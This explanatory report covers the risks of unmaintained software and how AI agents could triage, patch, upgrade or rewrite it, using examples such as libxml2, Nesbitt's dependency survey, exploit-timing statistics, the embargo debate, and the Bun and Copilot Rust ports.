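# Letting AI Agents Patch and Upgrade Abandoned Software: The Risks and How to Manage Them

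## What abandoned software is and why its flaws stay unfixed

Abandoned software is software that people still use, but nobody with the power to fix and release it responds any more. Much of it is open source, meaning that anyone may read the code, copy it and change the copy. Programmers share such code in packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number. The packages a program needs to work are its dependencies. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a company that picks ten packages may end up running several hundred. Programs usually fetch packages by name from a registry, a public download service such as npm (for the language JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python).

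A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a project or publish its releases. Many maintainers are volunteers. According to *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026), six people make up the core team of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over networks. They assess security reports and make the project's decisions, and they are not paid for the role. Other projects have one maintainer or none. Miller (2024), in a thesis proposal on how developers cope with abandoned dependencies, observes that users expect maintenance to continue, although many packages, including some widely used ones, stop being maintained.

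For a long time, unfixed flaws in abandoned software did less harm than one might expect, because hardly anybody spent time looking for them. An AI model can now search for them at almost no cost. A package with no known flaws may simply be unexamined, and attackers are among those examining such packages.

### From a report to an installed update

A bug in libxml2 illustrates the route a fix takes. libxml2 is a library that reads and writes XML, a text format for structured data. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* describes it as the de facto standard XML parser of the open-source world, present in practically every Linux system. Until September 2026, it mishandled the length of very long XPointer expressions, which point to parts of an XML document, and could run past the end of the memory reserved for them. Faults of this type can crash a program,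 and some let an attacker take it over.

A fix normally starts with a private report, so that attackers do not hear of the flaw first. GNOME's *libxml2* project page asks finders to open a confidential issue, which is a hidden entry in the project's list of problems. GLib, another GNOME library, uses the same process, and under GNOME's *Security policy for GLib* only the reporter and the maintainers can see such an entry. A reporter who has already written a fix attaches it there as a file. This is the first step that fails when the maintainer is absent, because no other volunteer can find the report or any fix attached to it. Finders commonly set a deadline and publish when it passes, so the flaw becomes public with no fix available.

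Even when someone reads the report, fixing the fault requires a patch, a small change to the existing code. Anyone can write a patch, but only someone with write access can merge it, that is, add it to the repository, the project's master copy of the code. If no such person is available, the patch may remain a publicly visible open proposal for years while the code stays faulty.

A merged patch doesn't protect people who install the published version until a maintainer makes a release. GNOME's *Maintainer's Guide* for libxml2 describes the steps. The maintainer raises the version number, inspects the archive that an automated job has built, tags the code to send the release to GNOME's download server, and then announces it. The XPointer fix was released this way in version 2.15.4 on 1 September 2026. This is the third point at which a fix can stall, because the right to publish often belongs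 to a single account. Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* calls this condition "maintained-not-shipping". Users can see fixes in the repository but can't install them, because the account's owner has left, has lost the device needed to log in, or worked for a company that no longer exists.

A CVE is a public identifier for one known security flaw, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. On 4 September, James copied the security notes for libxml2 2.15.4 to a public mailing list and added that he had no further details (*Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4*, 2026). A day later, Bonaccorso replied with eight CVE numbers, including CVE-2026-86142 for the XPointer flaw (*Re*, 2026). The project itself doesn't have to take part in this step. As of June 2025, neither libxml2 nor GNOME could issue CVE numbers (Brockmeier, *Libxml2's "no security embargoes"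 policy*, 2025). A package with no maintainer can therefore still collect CVEs, which alert attackers as well as users to its flaws.

The rest happens downstream, among those who build on the original project or use it (the original itself is upstream). Debian, a Linux distribution, assembles an operating system from thousands of packages, which its own volunteers look after. Debian's *CVE-2026-86142*, its page on the flaw, at first listed every branch of the system as vulnerable. Debian's *libxml2* page shows that version 2.15.4 entered the development branch on 5 September and the testing branch on 11 September. On 29 November it reached an optional add-on collection for the stable branch, which most cautious users run. The stable branch itself still had the flaw that day because it ships a much older libxml2, and Debian had scheduled the fix for the next stable update. So a user who did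 everything right could still be exposed almost three months after the release, even though everyone in the chain was working.

One advantage of distributions is that their packagers can apply a patch without waiting for upstream. On npm or PyPI, usually nobody can do this, because a package's name belongs to whoever registered it. An abandoned package there can also expose users to a vulnerability even if its own code has no flaw. If it accepts only version 1 of a dependency, and the dependency's maintainers publish a security fix in version 2, everyone who installs the abandoned package may be stuck on the vulnerable version. Allowing version 2 may take only a one-line edit, but nobody is around to make it.

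### Why the last commit is a poor test

An easy way to find abandoned packages is to flag any whose last commit (recorded change to the code) is more than two years old, but this also flags a lot of healthy software. Some of the most depended-on packages are about forty lines long, do one small job, and have needed no change since 2019. Such packages are finished rather than abandoned if their authors would still respond promptly to a security report.

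Some projects that should fail the same test pass it because they look busy. Nesbitt's list of ways a project can die includes the "benevolent zombie", where bots make every commit. The bots raise the version numbers of dependencies, merge their own changes and sometimes trigger releases. Coding agents on a schedule can now keep this up indefinitely with no human reading anything. Nesbitt also describes maintainers so worn down that they merge spelling corrections but leave anything that needs a decision.

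People who know a library well can also misjudge whether it is maintained. In August 2026, de Beer (2026) told the developers of the PHP language that libxml2 had had no maintainer since December 2025, and offered a replacement written in Rust. Others replied that the repository had many recent commits and that one of its maintainers occasionally helped the PHP project. One of these respondents also believed that the latest release dated from December, although GNOME's *libxml2 2.15.3* (2026) had come out in April with five security fixes.

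Companies also often cannot list all the software they run. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu, who directs that research group, recalls scanning companies' dependencies to find out which maintainers they should pay, and says the resulting lists were incomplete. Some packages contain other people's compiled code, which no manifest records, and a component can pass the end of its support with barely any signal.

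### Nesbitt's survey of critical packages

In May 2026, Andrew Nesbitt, who created ecosyste.ms, an open database of some 14.4 million packages, tried a better test. He checked for signs that someone with authority over a project would answer a report. He took the top packages from sixteen package managers, ranked by a combination of downloads and number of dependent projects, which gave him 8,606 packages in 5,874 repositories. For each repository he collected a year of commits, issues and proposed changes, along with who had closed or merged them, who held publishing rights, and which security advisories existed. He repeated the exercise in November with the same rules on 6,106 repositories (Nesbitt, 2026, *Weekend at Bernie's II*).

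| Class | What puts a repository there | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular commits by humans, or a release, in the past year | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Dormant | Little or no development, but someone with write access closed an issue, merged a change or made a commit in the past year | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| Dead | The owner archived it, or people filed issues or changes in the past year and nobody with write access responded | 12.1% | 11.8% |
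| Unknown | No issues, proposed changes or activity in the past year | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The dead class held 713 repositories in May. Owners had archived 322 of them, which blocks further changes and warns visitors. The other 391 still appeared to accept changes. In 243 of those, someone had proposed a change during the year, but nobody had merged any. Among the eleven registries with enough repositories to compare, the share of dead repositories ranged from 4.0% for conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, to 21.4% for the language Julia. It was 8.1% on PyPI, 11.3% on npm and 20.2% for the language Go. Nesbitt suspects that part of Go's figure comes from projects that moved and left an old address behind.

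Across the whole set, he found 110 published advisories with no patched version. By November there were 133. These are the worst cases for users because the flaw is public and they can't upgrade to fix it.

Nesbitt's rule deliberately undercounts dead repositories. It counts a repository as dead only if there is evidence that people sought a response and got none, or if its owner closed it. The roughly 1,100 repositories classed as unknown in May had no such requests to answer, and for many of them the first will be a security report. If all of them turned out to be abandoned, the dead share would rise from 12% to 31%. Even that assumes that every active and dormant project could deliver a fix, which seems too generous. A project counts as active even if its only releases come from an automated job, or if people commit every week but nobody can publish a release. In 156 of the dormant repositories,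 only one person had used write access all year. The count of advisories is also low, because it leaves out flaws that were fixed in the repository but never released. The survey covers only the top packages in each registry, so its figures can't be used to judge the millions below them.

Conversely, some projects are wrongly counted as dead. A project falls into this group if its maintainer ignored one silly issue and did nothing else all year, though that maintainer might well respond to a serious report.

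The November run also found 421 repositories that had been dead, dormant or unknown in May and were active again. Nesbitt found a coding agent in the commit history of nearly a quarter of them, and most of those commits came from the repository's top committer. Agents seem to have brought some owners back to projects they still controlled. That is encouraging for dormant software, but much less informative about projects whose owners have really gone. A burst of agent-written commits is also weak evidence that a person is reading the reports.

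### How libxml2 lost its only maintainer

libxml2, the library whose fix went so smoothly in September 2026, had nearly been left with nobody to make the release. Daniel Veillard wrote it and published it in 2000, and Nick Wellnhofer gradually took over the work. According to Brockmeier, Wellnhofer quit once in 2021, when he could no longer fund the work through security bounties, and came back in 2022 with a donation from Google. By mid-2025 the project had received a total of about $11,000, $10,000 of it from Google. Apple, Google and Microsoft were meanwhile shipping the library in their products.

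In May 2025 Wellnhofer announced that security reports were taking him several hours a week and that he would treat them like any other bug report, in public and without deadlines. The day before, an employee of a security company had opened three such reports. In one, the employee described a bug that could crash a program and asked for a CVE number and an expected fix date, but did not supply a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about a hundred similar bugs and did not consider them critical. He told critics that he would gladly train a successor but that "there simply aren't any candidates".

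Later that year Wellnhofer, writing as nwellnhof, announced in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer* that he would fix only regressions in version 2.15, and only until the end of December. A volunteer who had just taken on a related library offered to step in, but had to start by asking how the new input and output functions worked. The repository briefly carried a notice that the project was unmaintained and had known security issues, with the warning "It is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data."

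The library went without a maintainer until 9 December 2025, when Iván Chavero and Daniel Garcia Moreno took over, as Chavero reported on a mailing list. The next day they replaced the notice with a milder one. They still advise against using the library on untrusted data, promise only a best effort on security, and ask people who need a fix to contribute it.

libxml2 now has maintainers, who have published two releases with security fixes in 2026. But at the end of November Debian still listed eight open flaws that affect even version 2.15.4, at least one of which might let an attacker run code. The project's rules forbid AI-written issues, patches and comments, so an agent's patch can't currently be submitted upstream. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a post on GNOME's blog site, objects to rules of this kind in GNOME projects. Its author had reviewed well over a hundred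 suspected AI-written vulnerability reports in four weeks, and holds that most AI-written issue reports are now quite good. Commenters replied that volunteers can't tell the good reports from the plausible but worthless ones without doing the unpaid work the ban is meant to spare them.

Other central libraries are in a similar position. Pipping (2026), in *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich*, explains that libexpat, the other widely used XML parser written in C, had suspended its security work and had five known unfixed flaws when the city began paying its maintainer in August 2026, for up to six months. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, which encrypts network connections, have announced that they will stop in April 2027. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, doubts that a new team will appear by then and may have to drop curl's support for Mbed TLS. To keep up with its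 own flaws, curl's active team had just published 24 vulnerabilities with one release and carried 55 patches back into three older versions, in a six-week cycle.

### Closed products past the end of support

Commercial software can be abandoned too. A company can end support for a product that customers still use, usually with advance notice. XMLmind's *Change history*, for a commercial XML editor, includes a notice that the company plans to discontinue its products on 3 April 2027. The latest version is dated 29 September 2026, so here too the date of the last change would be a misleading sign of whether the software is abandoned.

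Anyone can read the code of an abandoned open-source package and write a patch, but getting the patch merged and published is difficult. Customers of an abandoned closed product normally have only the compiled program, which contains machine instructions rather than the source code that programmers wrote. Unless the company releases that source code, outsiders have to work on the machine instructions directly, put some protection around the program, or replace it.

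An agent here is an AI model that uses tools to work in steps. It reads the code, edits it, builds the program, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next edit. If no maintainer will answer a flaw report, an agent could write the patch, move the package to newer dependencies or rewrite the package, though not always correctly. Someone must still have the right to publish the result, either under the old name or as a fork, which is a separate copy that others develop and release.

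## How much time there is between disclosure and attack

Anyone who plans to fix abandoned software needs to know how quickly the fixes have to come. The usual yardstick is time to exploit (to exploit a flaw is to use it in an attack). It is a simple subtraction:

time to exploit = date of the first known attack − starting date

The time to attack is counted from either the day the flaw became public or the day its patch came out, and it is negative if attackers exploited the flaw before that day. Only attacks that somebody noticed count, so the first attack may have happened earlier.

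The published figures include one company's widely quoted average of minus seven days and another's median of 80 days. Both can be right, because the companies start counting at different points, use different kinds of average and look at different sets of flaws.

### An invented example

Suppose developers patch 1,000 flaws in a year, and investigators later find attacks on ten of them. Counted in days from the patch, the first attacks came at:

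−180, −60, 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 40, 53

These add up to −70, so the mean is −7 days. Reporting that attacks come a week before the patch on average would be accurate but misleading, because eight of the ten came after it. The median, the midpoint of the sorted list, is 10 days. Two long secret campaigns pulled the mean below zero.

If each flaw had become public 15 days before its patch, counting from that day instead would add 15 days to every figure. The mean would be 8 days and the median 25, with no change in what the attackers did.

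The choice of denominator matters even more. Attackers struck before a patch was available for 20% of the exploited flaws, but for only 0.2% of all flaws. The other 990 flaws were never exploited, so they have no time-to-exploit and are left out of any mean or median.

In October 2025 the security company Tenable measured how long flaws took to enter the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median was 10 days, but a few very late entries pulled the mean up to 50.

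### The current figures

The figure of minus seven is an estimated mean for 2025 from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measures how soon severe flaws reach CISA's catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared between January and June. It was published by VulnCheck, which keeps a larger catalogue than CISA's. The Zero Day Clock, a public website, combines the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues, and its *Methodology* explains its calculation and gives yearly results as of May 2026.

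| Source | Counting starts | Counting stops | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First attack | Mean of −7 days for 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Entry in CISA's catalogue | Median of 5.0 days and mean of 28.5 days for 2025, severe flaws only |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 |
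| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE | Earliest date in the catalogues | Median of 0.0 days for CVEs numbered 2025 and 2026 |

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant's mean time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint. At least two groups exploited it before the patch, and three more did so afterward. The flaw counts as negative in the statistics, but the patch could still have protected customers from the three later groups. Mandiant's measure also can't cover unpatched flaws in abandoned software, because they have no patch date to count from.

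Rapid7's figures fell too, from a median of 8.5 days and a mean of 61.0 the year before. They depend partly on how fast CISA lists flaws, which may be well after the first attack. Rapid7's August 2026 release reports that disclosures of severe flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539, but it doesn't give a newer median.

VulnCheck publishes the whole distribution, which is more useful than any average. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down the 495 flaws by how long each had been public:

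| Time from CVE to first evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or no CVE published yet | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

The median was 120 days in 2025 and has since fallen, even though the top row's share shrank from 29% to 23%. The drop came partly from growth in the second row, which was only 9% in 2025, and partly from a smaller share of flaws more than two years old.

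The Zero Day Clock shows the largest fall, with the median time from disclosure to attack dropping from 771 days for 2018 CVEs to 0.5 days for 2024 and zero for 2025. The way it groups flaws may explain much of this. It assigns each flaw to the year in its CVE number, so by May 2026 a 2018 flaw had had about eight years for a slow attack to appear, while a 2026 flaw had had a few months at most. The 2026 figure therefore leaves out any slow attacks still to come, and it is based on only 44 flaws.

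*Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on a competing database, VulnDB, makes further objections. It points out that few people recorded attacks systematically in 2018, so many of the Clock's early attack dates are probably too late. A CVE can also be published years after the flaw became public. One CVE from 1999 covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. If attackers strike after the real disclosure but before the CVE appears, the Clock wrongly counts a zero-day. It counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB counted 89. However, the critic can't show how much of the trend these problems explain without the Clock's raw data, and Flashpoint, the company behind VulnDB, also reports a steep fall in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from an average of 745 days to 44. The sources therefore agree that the time between disclosure and attack has shrunk, though their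 current estimates differ by months.

It is less clear how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, while new CVEs rose by 45% in six months. Attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But those data end in June 2026, and attacks often come months after disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

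### Where "28.3% of CVEs" comes from

Many articles state that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within a day of disclosure. If that were true, anyone looking after abandoned code would have to treat every new CVE as an emergency.

The number comes from *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025). VulnCheck found 159 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first quarter of 2025. For 28.3% of them, or 45 flaws (The Hacker News, 2025), that evidence appeared before the CVE was published or less than a day after. The percentage covers only flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, so it excludes the thousands of other CVEs published that quarter.

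VulnCheck itself soon dropped the denominator, shortening the finding in a press release to "28% of CVEs are exploited within the first 24 hours of disclosure". FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* then applied 28.3% to all disclosed vulnerabilities while describing Mandiant's report, which uses a different data set.

Based on the 2026 data, roughly one CVE in 300 is attacked by the day it is published. Flaws newly known to be exploited amounted to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months, and 23.43% of those exploited flaws were attacked by the day of publication. Multiplying the two gives 0.33%. The estimate is approximate because some of the exploited flaws have older CVEs and some attacks go unnoticed.

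### How a patch helps attackers

Before anyone fixes a flaw in an open-source library, an attacker has to search the whole library without knowing whether a flaw exists. A patch removes most of that search because it publicly shows which lines changed, and in a security fix those lines are usually at or near the flaw.

The attacker can then reason backwards from the new code to the flaw it fixes. If the new code rejects inputs above a certain length, the old code presumably accepted them and mishandled them. The attacker still has to work out whether outside data can reach those lines, and whether the fault does anything worse than crash the program. They can test this on a private copy of the old version. After that, everyone who hasn't installed the update is a possible target. Attackers can also compare two compiled versions of a closed-source product, though this is harder.

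With an open-source project, attackers can start as soon as the patch is in the repository, which may be long before users have a release to install.

This work used to take a skilled person days or weeks, so it mostly threatened software with many valuable users. An agent can read the change, trace how other code calls the altered lines, write a trial attack, run it and use the result to correct it. It can also do this for hundreds of obscure packages at once. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) cites an April 2026 demonstration in which Anthropic's Mythos model turned a CVE into a working exploit in hours, on its own and under controlled conditions. In a news story, *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, Condon of VulnCheck advises defenders to assume that attackers will turn patches into exploits "in short order".

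Counts of published exploit code are weaker evidence of this. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025, and its coverage grew by 16.5% in a year, but much of the growth was AI-written code, some of which didn't work.

### Madhavapeddy's argument about embargoes

The traditional defence is an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues that embargoes no longer give open-source projects any extra time. On 22 August he released a fix for cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml. The flaw could let a request reach files outside the folder a server meant to share. Minutes after he opened the public proposal containing the fix, his web server logged probes matching the exact pattern of the bug.

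He then set his own agents on the code, and they found the flaw from a rough idea of what it was. An attacker who had heard a rumour of it could have done the same well before the patch was public. Madhavapeddy wrote in a shorter post that the fix matters less than the knowledge that a bug exists.

The probes came after the proposal was public, so they show at most that somebody reads patches very quickly. Only the experiment with his own agents supports the stronger claim about rumours. It tested a single flaw of a common type, and the person directing the agents already knew the answer. This is weak evidence for a rule about all software, though other maintainers could easily repeat the experiment on their own bugs. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) repeats the warning and includes a comment from the programmer Simon Willison that such speed appears incompatible with current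 embargo practice. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises the remedy as patching and releasing faster.

Some projects are giving up embargoes simply to reduce their workload. In October 2026, curl began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public tracker, much as Wellnhofer had done with all reports at libxml2. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) recommends similar policies to other projects because they receive more reports than they can handle, and ordinary bugs take less work.

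By contrast, some defenders use the time before disclosure to prepare. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, describes how colleagues at the security company Semgrep got advance notice of a serious flaw and prepared detection rules and customer notices. Another company then disclosed the flaw about six hours early, before the vendor's patch was out. Even a day of secrecy was evidently useful to Semgrep's customers.

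These positions conflict less than they seem to. A short embargo still seems worthwhile when the few people who know about the flaw are all preparing a response. Waiting 90 days for a maintainer who has left is much harder to defend, because nobody is writing a fix and other people's agents may find the flaw in the meantime. Keeping a flaw in an abandoned package secret helps only if someone else has taken on the repair.

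### Consequences for abandoned code

When attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, faster patching can only limit how many more attackers follow. Preventing the first attack requires finding and fixing the flaw before attackers exploit it, or taking the old software out of their reach.

Publishing a fix can also do harm. A user who never installs it has the same flaw as before, but now attackers know where it is. Whether users as a group gain depends on three quantities:

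- *p*, the chance that attackers exploit the flaw in the next year if nobody publishes a patch
- *q*, the same chance for a user who stays on the old version after a patch is public
- *f*, the share of users who install the patch before an attack

Without publication, the average risk is *p*. With it, the average risk is (1 − *f*) × *q*, so publishing helps on average if *f* is greater than 1 − *p*/*q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%. Then more than 80% of users have to install the patch for publishing to lower the average risk, and the risk for everyone else rises fivefold. If cheap AI searching raises *p* to 40%, the threshold drops to 20%. So if Madhavapeddy is right that attackers hardly need the patch, that is a reason to publish fixes sooner. Nobody has good estimates of *p* for small packages, but *f* is often low. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months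 to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes Moody's research showing that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch even flaws already under attack.

The worst case is a patch that sits in a public proposal nobody can merge. Hardly anyone installs it, so *f* is close to zero, and disclosure puts users at risk with almost no protection in return. An agent that posted security fixes to dead repositories like those in Nesbitt's survey, with no way to release them, could leave users less safe than if it had done nothing.

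CISA's current directive, which Garrity summarises, recommends patching within as little as three days where there is evidence of attacks, or where a flaw is exposed, easy to attack automatically and severe in its effects. Most flaws in abandoned packages won't meet those conditions, which leaves time to test a patch properly. Older flaws still belong on the list, however, because 55 of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data had been public for more than four years before anyone saw an attack.

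## Choosing what to do and how much to leave to the agent

Users can deal with a flaw in an abandoned package by removing the package, replacing it, shielding it from attackers, patching it, upgrading it or rewriting it. Patching is often not the best choice. The first three options leave the package's own code alone, while the last three change it by increasing amounts. Changing more code usually creates more chances to break something, so it makes sense to consider the options in that order.

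### When abandonment matters to a project

In practice most people do nothing. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024), a survey of research, cites a finding that most projects exposed to an abandoned npm package never remove or replace it. Some of this is neglect, but some of it is reasonable. Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, interviewed 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects about which dependencies they would worry about losing. Four considerations kept coming up:

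- how deeply the project's code relies on the package
- whether good alternatives exist
- how important the package's function is to the project
- how soon changes elsewhere, such as a new version of the language, will force the project to act

The maintainers interviewed judged that abandonment would matter in 57 of 82 cases. A tiny package that pads text with spaces could go unmaintained for years without anyone noticing, while a tool that has to handle the newest TypeScript code soon becomes outdated.

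The researchers then had an AI model make the same judgement. It read the descriptions of the project and the package, looked at up to 50 places where the code used the package, scored the four considerations and gave a verdict. They tested it with 124 other maintainers on 372 dependencies, using a score where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1. The model scored 0.68 against the maintainers' first judgements and 0.84 against those they made after reading its reasoning. Miller and colleagues expect the true figure to be in between, since people tend to agree with an answer they are shown. Only 9% of the maintainers they invited responded, and the model, DeepSeek-V3, is much less capable than current ones.

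So an agent can probably pick out which of a few hundred dependencies are worth a person's attention. But the maintainers were judging the effect on their own projects, not the danger of an attack. Some of them didn't mind losing testing tools, because these never reach the finished product. Testing tools still run on developers' machines, though, where they can often reach passwords and publishing keys. Anyone sorting packages for security reasons needs to add a fifth question about what an attacker could reach through each package.

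### The six options

Removing a package makes sense when a project no longer uses it, or uses so little of it that a few lines of the project's own code could replace it. Removal takes little work and permanently ends the exposure. An agent can find every use, write the replacement code and run the tests. The main danger is that the agent will miss a use, for instance where a program builds the package's name while running and then loads it.

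Replacement requires a maintained alternative, which might be another package, a well-kept fork or a feature since added to the language. The interviewees cared a lot about whether the alternative offered the same functions under the same names. If it does, the switch may take one line. If not, somebody has to change every call, which is the kind of tedious, well-defined work agents do well. But the new package may handle unusual inputs differently, and it too may have only one maintainer.

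Isolation leaves the flawed code in place but keeps attackers away from it. One method is to run the package in a sandbox, with no access to the network or to files it doesn't need. Another is to filter out dangerous input before it reaches the package. Developers whose programs use libxml2 could have blocked documents with unusually long XPointer expressions while they waited for the release. Isolation needs nobody's permission and may take only hours, so it also suits closed products. However, a filter stops only the attacks its author thought of. An agent can write a filter and then spend a night trying to get past it, which is more testing than most filters receive.

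Patching suits a package that works well apart from one known, local fault. Writing the patch may take the least work. Someone also has to test it, find a way to release it and, if upstream is gone, maintain it in a fork for as long as people use the package. An agent can write the patch and do much of the testing, though its patches are sometimes wrong.

Upgrading makes sense when a newer version already contains the fix, or when an abandoned package keeps its users on an old version of other software. But the newer version brings all its other changes too. People put this work off for years. In an interview reported by 龙玥 in *Codex主管Tibo*, Tibo Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex, says models can now upgrade third-party dependencies across a whole codebase within hours. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the rewrites described below make it easy to believe. A big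 enough upgrade can turn into a rewrite. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Shopify had fallen so far behind on the framework under its mobile apps that it chose to rewrite the apps instead of upgrading.

A full rewrite is worth considering when a program's language or design keeps producing the same kind of flaw. C programs, for example, regularly access memory beyond what they have allocated, as libxml2 did, and fixing one such fault doesn't prevent others.

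### The Bun and Copilot rewrites

Programmers used to think it foolish to rewrite a working program. In a 2000 essay cited by Engineer's Codex, Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. In 2026, two large rewrites by AI agents made this view look dated, at least for some programs.

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes came from code that freed memory twice or used it after freeing it, and Rust's compiler rejects most such code. In May 2026 Sumner ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from a favorable account of the port.

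In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. He then tried the method on three files before having agents apply it to all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, two others, which saw only the change, were told to find reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than editing the code himself.

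Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. The roughly 60,000 tests make over a million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that none had been skipped or deleted. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The tests missed nineteen known regressions, which his team has since fixed.

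By contrast, GitHub moved its Copilot runtime, the program that runs Copilot's agents and their tools, from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time. The team shipped 135 releases along the way, so users never had to switch to a whole new program at once. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work. His *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) puts the new runtime at 800,000 lines, most of them written by agents over about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before anyone merges them. In August, GitHub (2026) told users that Copilot's command-line tool now ran on the Rust version.

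GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), who had used a similar headline, corrects this in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, noting that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub reports that the job took about $120,000 in AI charges and three weeks of his time.

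| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI charges | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |
| Who led it | The program's creator | A senior engineer with the product's team |

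The charges come to roughly 15 to 21 cents per line of new Rust. At that rate, a package of 2,000 lines would cost less than $500, so money isn't the obstacle to rewriting abandoned packages. But Sumner could tell when an agent had misunderstood Bun because he had written it, and Toub had the support of the product's own team. An abandoned package has no such person to rely on, and it often has few tests. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, but adds that agents miss behaviour that is hidden in the old program.

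Smaller ports also relied heavily on good tests or close direction. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who moved 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks, steering the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He required the new code to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the old code's. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a port that its author published as a fork. The port passes the original project's unmodified tests, but people actively maintain that project.

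In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI lets a few engineers modernise a multi-million-line codebase in months. His concern is the old systems of governments and banks. Sumner's port of Bun was faster than the advertised target, but it is weak evidence about systems whose authors have left, because Bun was five years old and its author was still working on it.

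### A rule for deciding

Whether to patch comes down to comparing the harm a patch prevents with the harm and expense it causes. Patch if

(1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* > *b* × *B* + *c*

where

- *p* is the chance of an attack through this flaw over some period, say a year, if nobody does anything
- *L* is the loss if the attack happens
- *q* is the chance that the patch fails to fix the flaw (in the previous section *q* stood for something else)
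- *b* is the chance that the patch breaks something
- *B* is the cost of that breakage
- *c* is the cost of the work, including testing

The left side is the average loss that the patch prevents. The right side is the average cost of patching.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a 2% chance of an attack that would cost it $1,000,000. An agent's patch has a 30% chance of not working and a 5% chance of breaking something, which would cost $100,000. The work costs $2,000. The expected benefit of patching is 0.7 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $14,000, and the expected cost is 0.05 × $100,000 + $2,000 = $7,000, so the company should patch. If the chance of an attack is only 0.5%, the company shouldn't patch, because the expected benefit falls to $3,500 while the expected cost stays at $7,000.

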